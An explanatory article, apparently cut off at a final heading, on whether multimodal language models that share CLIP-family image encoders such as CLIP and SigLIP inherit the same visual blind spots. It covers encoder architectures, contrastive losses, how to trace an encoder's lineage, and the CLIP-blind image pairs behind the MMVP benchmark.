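# Shared blind spots in multimodal language models that use the same image encoder

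## How multimodal language models read images, and why many share an encoder

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. In the usual open design, a separate network, the vision encoder, turns the image into a list of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the vectors for the words of the question. Many developers download an encoder from the CLIP family, a group of encoders trained to match images with their captions, instead of training their own. OpenAI's CLIP came first, in 2021, and SigLIP, EVA-CLIP, MetaCLIP and DFN followed.

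If many models share one encoder, a flaw in it could appear in all of them. In 2024, researchers found that multimodal models from different developers failed on the same pairs of images, and on simple drawings in which they had to count overlapping circles or line crossings. These failures were blamed on the shared encoder. Later work weakened that explanation, because the encoder's output often contains the information that the model fails to report. Evaluating the explanation requires knowing what information the encoder passes on and what it was trained to do.

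### One image through a LLaVA-type model

The standard example is LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview, still uses LLaVA as the minimal template for multimodal language models. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes its successor, LLaVA-1.5, which has the same design but uses larger images.

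Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a dog and asks which way the dog is facing. The software first scales the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels, the only size its encoder, CLIP-ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, accepts. The encoder cuts the image into patches 14 pixels on a side (the "14" in its name), which gives a grid of 24 × 24 = 576 patches. It converts the 588 numbers in each patch (14 × 14 pixels, three colours) into a vector of 1,024 numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. It also adds to the sequence one vector, the [CLS] token, that doesn't correspond to any patch.

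The 577 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 in this encoder according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). In each layer, every vector takes in information from all the others, so the vector for a patch on the dog's ear eventually includes information about the rest of the dog. The encoder outputs 576 patch tokens, one per square of the image, and one summary vector, the final state of [CLS].

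LLaVA-1.5 drops the summary vector and sends the patch tokens to the connector, a small two-layer network that maps them into the language model's input space. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that the connector turns a 576 × 1,024 table of numbers into a 576 × 5,120 table, where 5,120 is the width of a word vector in the 13-billion-parameter version. In the original LLaVA, the connector was a single matrix W, so that H = W·Z, where Z is the encoder's output and H is the language model's input. Both connectors process each patch token separately, so only the encoder or the language model can compare patches, such as those showing the dog's nose and tail.

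The 576 converted vectors take their place beside the vectors for the question, and the language model writes its answer one token at a time, following

p(answer | image, question) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. No pixel reaches the language model by any other route.

CLIP compares an image with a caption using only the summary vector, which it projects down to 768 numbers. The patch tokens hold 576 × 1,024 = 589,824 numbers, more than the 338,688 colour values of the scaled image. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the [CLS] token. They tested it on photographs of two household objects, one to the left or right of the other. Pair accuracy, the share of image pairs for which a model is right on both images, fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. Guessing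 gives 25%. In this model at least, the language model needs the patch tokens to locate objects.

### Training on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce one vector, in a space common to both. The measure of fit between them is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

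cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. CLIP scales all its vectors to length one, so the similarity is the dot product.

Training proceeds in batches of N = 32,768 pairs. Write xᵢ for the vector of image i and yⱼ for the vector of caption j. CLIP computes all N² similarities, about a billion, of which only N belong to true pairs. The contrastive loss, in the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), who restate it in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, is

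L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log( exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ].

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i from the N captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption i. Training pushes both towards one. The factor t is a learned scale, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. At that cap, a caption whose cosine similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than another's is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable, so even within CLIP small differences in angle can determine which caption is picked.

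SigLIP, the encoder that Zhai and colleagues trained, replaces this choice among N candidates with a separate yes-or-no question for every pairing:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t xᵢ·yⱼ + b) ), with σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ).

Here zᵢⱼ is +1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. The bias b starts at −10, so an untrained model with similarities near zero gives each pairing a probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the actual share of true pairs in a batch of 32,768. (The typeset formula in the SigLIP paper reverses the sign of b. The paper's pseudocode and the restatement in *BiCLIP* (2026) both add b, and only that version fits the starting value.) The sigmoid loss saves memory and works better in batches below about 16,000, but the wrong captions are still whichever ones happen to be in the same batch.

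### What the loss rewards and what it leaves alone

Suppose the earlier dog image has the caption "our dog at the beach". To lower the loss, the image's vector has to be closer to the vector for this caption than to those for 32,767 others. Nearly all of those captions describe something else, such as cars, recipes or weddings, so features for "dog" and "beach" are enough to rule out most of them. Encoding which way the dog faces would help only if the batch also had a caption for a similar scene with the dog facing the other way, which rarely happens in a random batch.

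Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this reasoning in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard test sets, or cut the images into pieces and rearranged them, and most models lost little accuracy at matching images with captions. A model can evidently do well at matching without using information about how the parts of a scene relate. They then fine-tuned CLIP on batches that contained near-duplicate images and captions with words swapped. Accuracy at choosing between descriptions like "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" rose from 63% to 81%, with chance at 50%. So a contrastive loss can teach relations when the batch contains examples that are hard to match without them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original weakness lay in the image encoder, because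 the score also depends on the text encoder.

The captions are also a problem because they leave out much of what the images show. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined LAION-2B, a public collection of image–text pairs used to train OpenCLIP, an open replication of CLIP. They searched the captions for keywords and checked samples of 100 by hand. They estimate that 0.1% of the captions state a spatial relation visible in the image, 1.7% give a count and 0.1% contain a relevant negation. The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%. People write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog" because readers don't usually need to know the animals' positions. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) gives an earlier estimate that a caption mentioned on average 2.7 of the 8.04 main objects in its image.

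More data of the same kind may not fix this. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes and training lengths, and found that errors on spatial relations did not fall with more computation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

The encoder may still keep details that captions leave out. The loss neither rewards nor penalises keeping the dog's direction, and features that help to recognise a dog may also carry its orientation. The tests above also score the summary vector against a text, whereas a LLaVA-type model receives patch tokens. CLIP's loss affects patch tokens only through what the summary vector draws from them, and the patch tokens leaving the last layer do not enter the loss at all. That may be one reason why Liu and colleagues got slightly better results on a set of science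 questions with features from the layer before the last (90.92% against 89.96%). They guessed that the last layer favours global, abstract properties over local ones. The gap is under one percentage point, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

Newer encoders in the family are also trained differently. SigLIP 2, by Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), adds a decoder, used only during training, that reads the patch tokens and is trained to write captions, locate described regions and describe given regions. The last fifth of training adds two objectives that use only images. Arguments about what caption matching fails to reward therefore apply fully to the 2021 CLIP but only partly to SigLIP 2.

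### An encoder trained without text

The best-known encoder trained with the image-only objectives is Meta's DINOv2. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained it on 142 million images without captions, arguing that captions only approximate what an image contains. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The two copies receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The loss is −Σ pₜ log pₛ, where pₜ and pₛ are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to a set of learned categories. A second loss trains the student to predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student.

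Predicting a hidden patch from its neighbours encourages the network to encode layout and local detail that no caption mentions. This makes DINOv2 a useful second check on whether two images differ visually, and *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), the paper that first made the case against CLIP in multimodal models, uses it that way. But DINOv2 has blind spots of its own, because training it to match crops favours features that survive cropping. Its successor, DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), scales the approach to 7 billion parameters.

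### Why developers reuse an encoder

The most obvious reason to share an encoder is that training a new one takes so much computation. Radford and colleagues trained their largest CLIP vision transformer for 12 days on 256 V100 graphics processors, or about 74,000 processor-hours. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5, which starts from that encoder, in about 26 hours on eight A100s, or 208 processor-hours. Because the A100 is faster, the difference in computation is somewhat smaller than the 350-fold difference in processor-hours, but it is still very large. The amounts of training data differ on a similar scale: 400 million pairs for CLIP, against 558,000 samples for LLaVA-1.5's first training stage and 665,000 for its second. Training a new encoder has since come to take even more computation. SigLIP 2 processed 40 billion training examples on up to 2,048 of Google's TPU chips.

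CLIP features are also partly aligned with language already, because CLIP's training arranges them by the things people name in captions. This is presumably why the original LLaVA could connect them to a language model with a single matrix, fitted on 595,000 image–caption pairs. The alignment is incomplete because CLIP was trained to match images with the output of its own text encoder, not with LLaVA's language model. When the LLaVA team skipped the stage that fits the matrix, accuracy on the science questions fell by 5.11 points.

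LLaVA's encoder stays frozen during both training stages, meaning that its weights do not change. The first stage adjusts only the connector, and the second adjusts both the connector and the language model. Freezing saves computation and protects features that training on a small dataset might damage. It also means that two developers who download the same weights, scale images the same way and read the same layer get the same function from image to patch tokens, along with its limits. For example, LLaVA-1.5 works at 336 pixels because no public CLIP encoder accepted a higher resolution, and its high-resolution variant gets around this limit by encoding sections of the image separately.

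### The bottleneck argument

*Eyes Wide Shut?* offers as a natural hypothesis that limitations of a pretrained vision model carry over to the multimodal models that adopt it. One version of this idea is strictly true. Let g(x) be the encoder's complete output for image x, including the effect of scaling, and let h be everything downstream: connector, language model, decoding. The answer to question q is then h(g(x), q). If two images give g(x₁) = g(x₂), it follows that

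h(g(x₁), q) = h(g(x₂), q) for every question q and every h.

A larger language model, a better connector, or more training of either does not help tell the two images apart, no matter which company built h. If the language model samples its answers at random, each possible answer has the same probability for both images, though the sampled answers may differ.

Suppose the dog faces left in one image and right in the other, but the encoder's outputs are identical for both. A model that always gives its most probable answer is right on at most one of the two, so its pair accuracy is zero. A model that samples "left" with probability p is right on both with probability at most p(1 − p), which is at most one quarter.

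Different images sometimes produce identical outputs. Scaling a photograph from 3,360 pixels wide to 336 reduces each block of about ten by ten pixels to one, so two photographs that differ only in finer detail can become the same input. But the argument applies only to information that passes through g. Fine-tuning the encoder changes g, and adding a second encoder or feeding in enlarged sections of the image gives the language model information by another route.

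Most importantly, the argument holds only if the encoder's outputs are identical, not just similar. *Eyes Wide Shut?* studies CLIP-blind pairs, which are visibly different images that CLIP encodes as nearly the same. It infers that CLIP has probably encoded at least one image in each pair ambiguously. That is a reasonable suspicion, but it does not follow from the equation above, because a later network can amplify a small difference. The patch tokens also contain more numbers than the scaled image, so limited capacity does not force the encoder to give different images the same output.

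A model can still answer wrongly when the encoder gives two images different outputs. Different outputs guarantee that some h could tell the images apart, but not that the h a developer trained can. A wrong answer may therefore be an encoding failure, in which the encoder's output lacks the needed information, or a use failure, in which the output contains the information but the model still gets the answer wrong. Several models can share either kind of failure. Developers who reuse an encoder often reuse connector designs and training data too, and those could cause common errors even if the encoder had kept all the information in the image.

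## Establishing which encoder a model uses

Attributing a blind spot to a shared encoder requires showing that the models share one. This can be hard because "uses CLIP" may mean an exact copy of OpenAI's weights or a new network trained in a similar way. *Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of 26,000 papers, describes CLIP as a common frozen encoder in later multimodal models. That description fits the LLaVA models better than models from 2025 and 2026, many of which start from SigLIP, train the encoder further, or have no encoder.

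### Tracing an encoder through its published files

An open model usually has four things to check: the technical report, the model card (the page that accompanies the files), the configuration file and the weights themselves. Only the report and the card are likely to explain how the developer trained the encoder. The configuration file lists the network's dimensions, which training does not change. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of cases in which small models beat larger ones, identified the encoders of four model families from reports or cards and confirmed them against the configuration files.

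*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the image encoder in Google's Gemma 3 as a 400-million-parameter variant of SigLIP that takes images of 896 × 896 pixels. Google fine-tuned the encoder on data from visual-assistant tasks, then froze it and used it in the 4B, 12B and 27B models (B stands for billions of parameters). Google computed the encoder's output for each image in advance and trained the language models on the stored vectors, so this training could not have changed the encoder.

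The next step is to check the configuration against the report. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lists the values for the 4B and 12B models: a SigLIP-type network with 27 layers, vectors of 1,152 numbers, an inner width of 4,304 and patches 14 pixels on a side. Each layer of a standard vision transformer has four square matrices for attention and two matrices for the feed-forward step, which processes each vector separately. That gives

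27 × (4 × 1,152² + 2 × 1,152 × 4,304) ≈ 411.1 million parameters.

The matrix that converts patches into vectors adds 0.7 million parameters. An image of 896 × 896 pixels has 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, and their position codes add 4.7 million. Small bias and scaling terms add another 0.4 million. The total is 416.9 million, and the report gives 417 million.

So the report and the configuration describe the same network, but neither identifies the file that Google started from. Google may have started from the public SigLIP-SO400M for 384-pixel images, which has the same patch size and vector width, but Gemma 3's encoder cannot be that file unchanged. Gemma 3 needs 4,096 position codes, while *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a report on a small Spanish-language cybersecurity model that uses the file as its encoder, gives the file's output as 27 × 27 = 729 patch tokens.

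Comparing weights can show whether one encoder descends from another. One method is to treat the same attention matrix from each file as a long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity between the two lists. Exact copies give 1. Two unrelated matrices of 1,152 × 1,152 entries, with values scattered around zero, typically give a similarity within about 0.001 of zero, since 1/√(1,152²) ≈ 0.0009. A value well above that points to common ancestry, even if later training has changed the weights. A low value is less conclusive, because long training or a rearrangement of the network can hide a common origin.

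Matching dimensions are much weaker evidence. The larger encoder in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has the same depth, vector width, number of attention heads and inner width as Gemma 3's, and some researchers class it with SigLIP 2. But Google reports 550 million parameters for it, and the formula above gives only 411 million. Adding a third feed-forward matrix to each layer, as many recent transformers do, raises the total to 545 million. The same change raises the smaller encoder's total from 113 to 151 million, against a reported 150 million. These counts suggest a different architecture, which could not simply load SigLIP's weights. Google does not name SigLIP in the report or explain how it pretrained these encoders, so their origin is uncertain.

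Second-hand descriptions need checking too. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, describes the encoders of Alibaba's Qwen models as natively trained, but Alibaba states in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) that Qwen3-VL's encoder started from official SigLIP 2 files. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) treats Gemma 3's encoder as a "pure" SigLIP, although it was fine-tuned before it was frozen. The list of configuration values used above labels the encoder of two InternVL3.5 models "InternViT-6B-style", but the dimensions beside the label imply about 300 million parameters, and Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) list InternViT-300M for both models in *InternVL3.5*.

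### Four degrees of sharing

The extent to which a model shares its encoder can depend on which model it is compared with. Gemma 3's three sizes have identical encoders, for example, but Gemma 3 and another SigLIP-based model may share only the weights their encoders started from.

Models are most closely related when they use the same frozen encoder weights. LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3-V and LLaMA-3-V connect different language models to the same CLIP-ViT-L/14 encoder at 336 pixels. If they also scale images the same way and read the same layer, the bottleneck argument applies to all three. The prediction is weaker for images that the encoder separates only slightly. All three models should have difficulty with these images, but they may give different answers. Gemma 3 shows how much accuracy can differ between models with the same encoder. *On the Limits of Scale* made 666 comparisons between a smaller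 and a larger Gemma 3 model on individual subtasks, and in 26 of them the smaller model got at least five more questions right. Both models in every pair use the same encoder, so those gaps must come from the parts after it.

Other models start from the same weights but train them further. Alibaba first trained Qwen3-VL's SigLIP 2 encoder on images of varying resolution. It then froze the encoder for 67 billion tokens while the connector learned, and trained the whole model on about 2.1 trillion more. Such a model should inherit some of the original encoder's weaknesses, but how many depends on what the later training rewards. There is evidence in both directions on how much the starting point matters:

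- *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested whether a probe, a small model trained on the encoder's vectors, could recover an object's usual colour from a greyscale image. In one comparison, the encoder of Google's PaliGemma before and after multimodal training differed by only 1.9 percentage points. Here the training changed little.
- *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) trained two otherwise identical encoders on the same schedule, one starting from a text model's weights and one from scratch. The first stayed better at reading text in images. The second scored 52.89 against 43.41 on BLINK, a test of visual perception. The starting weights still affected which tasks the model failed, though these weights came from a text model and not from CLIP.

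Tests of a model of this kind should use the encoder extracted from the finished model, because two images that have nearly identical embeddings in the public SigLIP 2 may no longer have them in Qwen3-VL's version.

Some encoders are more distantly related: their weights were trained separately, but with the same recipe or on overlapping data. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Alibaba pretrained the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL with a CLIP-style objective and then trained it together with the language model. If the argument about captions is right, such encoders should be weak on the same kinds of content, such as spatial relations, but they may not fail on the same individual images.

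In an experiment that bears on that prediction, Zhang blurred the part of each image that a question asked about and measured how far the probabilities for the next word moved. The six models tested tended to ignore the blur on the same images. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.37 between models of different families and 0.51 within a family. Zhang attributes the agreement across families to contrastive pretraining, the one component they have in common. But the experiment can't test this explanation, because it included no model whose encoder was pretrained another way. The models may also agree because some questions are easy to answer without looking closely. The higher correlation within families doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder either. Three of the four pairs behind it are Qwen models, and two of those three pair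 Qwen3-VL, whose encoder started from SigLIP 2, with a Qwen2.5-VL model, whose encoder did not.

Finally, a model may have an encoder unrelated to the CLIP family, or no encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) trains encoders from scratch for its experiments. Its default encoder has 27 layers and 0.4 billion parameters, the same depth and roughly the same size as SigLIP-SO400M, which is another reason not to infer an encoder's origin from its dimensions. *Penguin-VL* (2026) starts its encoder from the weights of a language model. Gemma 4 12B has no encoder. It uses a single matrix of 35 million parameters to convert patches of 48 × 48 pixels into the language model's input. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) estimates that training SigLIP 2 took at least about 3 × 10²² operations, so a model without an encoder gives up a great deal of prior training.

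If these models fail on the same items as CLIP-based models, the cause is probably not an inherited encoder. They are therefore the natural control group, but an imperfect one, because errors can also spread through training data. For example, Alibaba used a version of Qwen2.5-VL to rewrite image captions for Qwen3-VL. Details that the older model missed could be absent from the newer model's training text, whichever encoder the newer model uses.

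### Thirteen models compared

The table classifies each model by its relation to a published CLIP-family encoder. If a source identifies the encoder but doesn't specify whether it was trained further, the table leaves both possibilities open.

| Model | Year | Vision encoder | Degree of sharing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2023 | CLIP-ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | Same frozen weights | Liu and colleagues |
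| Idefics3-8B | 2024 | SigLIP-SO400M | Same weights, frozen or trained further | Zhang |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2025 | Alibaba's own, pretrained with a CLIP-style objective | Same recipe | *A failure of Imagination* |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | 2025 | SigLIP, 400M variant | Trained further, then frozen and shared by all three sizes | *Gemma 3 Technical Report* |
| InternVL3.5 | 2025 | InternViT-300M or InternViT-6B | Trained further from InternVL's own encoders; link to CLIP weights open | Wang and colleagues |
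| Qwen3-VL | 2025 | SigLIP 2, Large or SO-400M | Same starting weights, trained further | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Molmo 2 | 2026 | SigLIP 2 SO-400M | Same weights, frozen or trained further | *On the Limits of Scale* |
| VectraYX-Vision-1B | 2026 | SigLIP-SO400M, 384 pixels | Same frozen weights by default | *VectraYX-Vision-1B* |
| Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B, 26B, 31B) | 2026 | Google's own, 150M or 550M | Frozen; origin undisclosed | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
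| Gemma 4 12B | 2026 | None | None | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Penguin-VL | 2026 | Started from language-model weights | No shared starting weights | *Penguin-VL* |
| Youtu-Parsing-Omni | 2026 | Started from Qwen3-0.6B, a text model | No shared starting weights | *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* |
| *Unbundling* test models | 2026 | Trained from scratch | No shared starting weights | *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* |

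None of the 2025 or 2026 models in the table is reported to use OpenAI's CLIP as its encoder. A flaw found in CLIP in 2024 may well exist in its successors, but only testing them would show whether it does. Developers still reuse encoders from the same family, and Idefics3, Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL, Molmo 2 and VectraYX-Vision-1B all use ones from Google's SigLIP line. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are separate sets of weights, so a flaw in one need not appear in the other.

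A developer's own name for an encoder can leave its origin unclear. The smaller encoder in InternVL3.5, InternViT-300M, has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, as CLIP-ViT-L/14 does. That is a reason to look up how InternViT-300M originated and to compare the weights, but it does not establish that the encoder was derived from CLIP. Wang and colleagues also updated every parameter during pretraining, so even two InternVL3.5 models that started from the same InternViT file end up with different encoders.

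### Closed models

None of these checks works on a model whose developer publishes neither weights nor configuration. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture when it released the model in 2023. A year later it described GPT-4o as a single network that processes text, images and audio, but that description does not establish how the image-processing part was initialized. Google wrote in 2023 that Gemini's visual encoding drew on its earlier Flamingo, CoCa and PaLI models. Flamingo and CoCa learned partly by matching images with texts, so early Gemini models may have used a similar training method, but Google did not identify an encoder. Anthropic has not publicly named an encoder for Claude.

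*Gemma 3 Technical Report* says that Gemma 3 was designed alongside Gemini and uses Gemini 2.0's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. It does not say that Gemma 3 also uses Gemini's vision encoder, so Google's open models do not establish which encoder Gemini uses.

It is tempting to infer the encoder from behaviour instead, since GPT-4V and Gemini also did far worse than people on CLIP-blind pairs. How much such a result should count depends on how often models without the encoder fail too:

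odds of a shared encoder after the failure = odds before × P(failure | shared) / P(failure | not shared).

A failure that a closed model shares with CLIP-based models is weak evidence that it uses CLIP's encoder. Suppose models with CLIP's encoder fail on 80% of some set of image pairs, and models with unrelated encoders fail on 60%. One failure then multiplies the odds that the closed model uses CLIP by 80/60, or about 1.33, which raises a 20% probability to 25%. Many failures together are weaker evidence than multiplying by 1.33 for each one would suggest, because similar images tend to be hard for the same reason. A shared failure would be stronger evidence if models known to use other encoders got the same items right.

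## Finding image pairs that an encoder confuses

To find out what an encoder misses, researchers need pairs of images that look different to people but that the encoder represents almost identically. A million images make about 500 billion pairs, too many to search by eye. In 2024, *Eyes Wide Shut?* automated the search and used the results to build a test called MMVP (MultiModal Visual Patterns). People did well on the test, but multimodal models did badly. How much CLIP explains the models' poor results depends on how the test selects its pairs and scores the answers.

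### Erroneous agreement between captions

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) first used this method on text, in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*. They studied CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators use to process prompts, and searched for "erroneous agreement", where two inputs with different meanings produce the same output. If "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" lead to the same picture, that picture is wrong for at least one of the prompts, so the search can find such cases without anyone labelling the right output in advance.

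Their program compares every pair of sentences in a collection. It keeps the 150 pairs that CLIP rates most similar among those that a second text encoder, DistilRoBERTa, gives a cosine similarity below 0.7. GPT-4 reads these pairs, proposes general types of failure, such as ignoring negation or quantifiers, and writes new pairs of each type. The program found 14 types in two collections of captions. When the researchers withheld the pairs and asked language models for likely failures, the models named only 2 of the 14.

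Tong and colleagues also checked whether the confusion carried over to finished systems. Five text-to-image systems made errors on 80.0% of the new pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline. Image generators make many mistakes anyway, so without the baseline the 80.0% would be weak evidence about CLIP.

### From captions to CLIP-blind pairs

*Eyes Wide Shut?*, of which Tong is also the first author, applies the same idea to images. The procedure has five steps:

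1. Take a large collection of images. The paper uses ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics.
2. Encode each image with CLIP-ViT-L/14 and with DINOv2-ViT-L/14, the encoder trained without text.
3. Keep pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. These are the CLIP-blind pairs.
4. Look at each pair, pick out a visible difference and write a simple question about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?"
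5. Ask a multimodal model the question about each image separately, so that the first answer cannot influence the second.

The finished test has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

For vectors of length one, a cosine similarity of 0.95 means an angle of about 18 degrees and a distance of 0.32, while a similarity of 0.6 means 53 degrees and a distance of 0.89. The two CLIP vectors in a pair are therefore close but not identical, so the strict bottleneck argument doesn't apply to them. They are also summary vectors, and images with similar summary vectors can have quite different patch tokens.

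The thresholds suit these two encoders but may not suit others, because encoders differ in how widely they spread their vectors. Someone repeating the search with SigLIP 2 would do better to keep a fixed share of the most similar pairs, much as Tong and colleagues kept the top 150 captions.

DINOv2 strongly affects the result because it determines which differences count. The search will never find a kind of difference that neither DINOv2 nor CLIP represents. The detail in the question also may not be the one that separated the images in DINOv2. For example, two photographs of dogs might differ there mainly because of their backgrounds, while the question is about which way the dogs face. A person checks that this difference is visible, but the search doesn't show that CLIP's vectors lack that particular detail.

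Ranjan, Wen and Bhat (2024), in *Unveiling Glitches*, relied on DINOv2 even more. They used both CLIP and DINOv2 to find the ten nearest neighbours of each photograph in the Flickr8k collection, and treated disagreements as failures of CLIP. They then had GPT-3.5 name the faults from the captions alone. The 14 resulting faults, such as confusing action with stillness, are useful as hypotheses. They aren't good evidence that CLIP has these faults, because in any disagreement DINOv2 could be the one that is wrong.

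### Why scores below 25% are informative

MMVP scores models by pair accuracy, which counts a pair only if both answers are correct. *ESC* (2026), a study of self-correction in multimodal models, explains that the two images in a pair share a question and a set of options but require different answers. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, and a model that always gives both images the same answer gets half the questions right but no pairs.

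Reporting the share of questions right alongside the pair accuracy reveals what kind of errors a model makes. Let q be the share of questions answered correctly and a the pair accuracy. With two options, a model that is right on only one image must have repeated its answer. It follows that

share of pairs with the same answer twice = 2(q − a),

share of pairs with both answers wrong = 1 − 2q + a.

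If a model guesses on the pairs it can't tell apart, it should get both images wrong about as often as it gets both right by luck. If it instead always gives the same answer, it should almost never get both wrong.

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, four volunteers answered an average of 95.7% of the questions correctly. The models were scored by pair, so their results aren't directly comparable with that figure. The volunteers' average pair accuracy must lie between 91.4%, if every mistake fell in a different pair, and 95.7%, if mistakes always fell on both questions in a pair. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, had a pair accuracy of 38.7%. Google's Gemini was the only other model to score above 25%.

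A model can score under 25% by guessing or by usually giving the same answer for both images in a pair. Guessing gets 37.5 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of 5.3. LLaVA-1.5 got 37 pairs (24.7%), which is almost exactly that average. The original LLaVA, with 336-pixel images, got 9 pairs (6.0%). Guessing would produce a score that low extremely rarely, so the model must usually have given the same answer for both images.

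That does not show whether these were encoding failures or use failures. A strong preference for one answer, such as "yes", could have outweighed the evidence from the image.

The paper tests whether the wording of the questions explains GPT-4V's errors. Swapping the order of the two options changed its score from 38.7% to 40.3%, and replacing the labels (a) and (b) with (1) and (2) changed it to 37.3%. The paper concludes that the fault lies in the vision encoder, not in the language model or the alignment between them. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that GPT-4V probably does not favor the first option or a certain label. A model that prefers the word "open" to "closed" would prefer it in either position.

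### Nine patterns and ten encoders

To find out what the pairs had in common, the researchers gave GPT-4 the MMVP questions and options and asked for general patterns that an image encoder handles poorly. GPT-4 returned nine. The researchers then built a second test, MMVP-VLM, which examines CLIP-type models directly, without a language model. It has 15 pairs for each pattern, 135 in all, some adapted from MMVP and some new. Each pair consists of two images and two short descriptions, and a model has to match both correctly. Guessing independently for each image would again succeed 25% of the time.

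The table shows the share of pairs that the two versions of OpenAI's CLIP-ViT-L/14 matched correctly, and the range across all ten encoders in *Eyes Wide Shut?*.

| Pattern | What the questions ask about | CLIP, 224 pixels | CLIP, 336 pixels | Range of ten encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Which way something faces or moves | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0–26.7% |
| Presence of specific features | Whether a certain element is there | 13.3% | 20.0% | 6.7–26.7% |
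| State and condition | For example, whether the ground is wet | 20.0% | 40.0% | 20.0–73.3% |
| Quantity and count | How many objects there are | 20.0% | 20.0% | 6.7–40.0% |
| Positional and relational context | Where objects are relative to others | 13.3% | 6.7% | 6.7–33.3% |
| Colour and appearance | What colour something is | 53.3% | 20.0% | 20.0–66.7% |
| Structural and physical characteristics | Physical features of an object | 20.0% | 33.3% | 13.3–46.7% |
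| Text | Words or symbols in the image | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7–26.7% |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Where the camera was | 13.3% | 33.3% | 13.3–53.3% |
| Average | | 19.3% | 20.0% | 19.3–39.3% |

GPT-4 derived the patterns from the questions, so they partly reflect what the question writers noticed. Two similar photographs of a dog will often differ in the direction the dog faces, whether or not CLIP encodes it. Nobody derived patterns in the same way from pairs that CLIP separates well, so the list is not evidence that these differences are especially common among pairs that CLIP confuses.

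The ten encoders include SigLIP, DFN, MetaCLIP and EVA-CLIP models as well as OpenAI's. The paper concludes that larger networks and more training data help with only two patterns: colour and appearance, and state and condition. Model size seems to matter less than one might expect. The largest model, an EVA-CLIP model with 5.0 billion parameters, averaged 33.3%, while a SigLIP model with 0.9 billion averaged 37.8%. Larger images did not consistently help either. Going from 224 to 378 pixels lowered DFN's average from 39.3% to 34.8%.

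But the claim that the other seven patterns resist improvement is too strong for viewpoint, where three encoders scored 53.3%, compared with 13.3% for OpenAI's 224-pixel CLIP. These encoders differ from CLIP in training data, and SigLIP also uses a different loss function, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale. Each pair accounts for 6.7 percentage points of a pattern's score, so a difference of two or three pairs on a single pattern means little.

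Light retraining of CLIP has not solved the problem. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's ViT-L/14 further with a contrastive loss, a penalty for drifting from its original vectors and a loss that pushes the similarities between images toward DINOv2's. The retrained model averaged 24.2% on MMVP-VLM over three runs, still slightly below chance. They kept the text encoder frozen, so some of the remaining errors may come from descriptions that it can't tell apart.

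### Do CLIP's weaknesses match the models' weaknesses?

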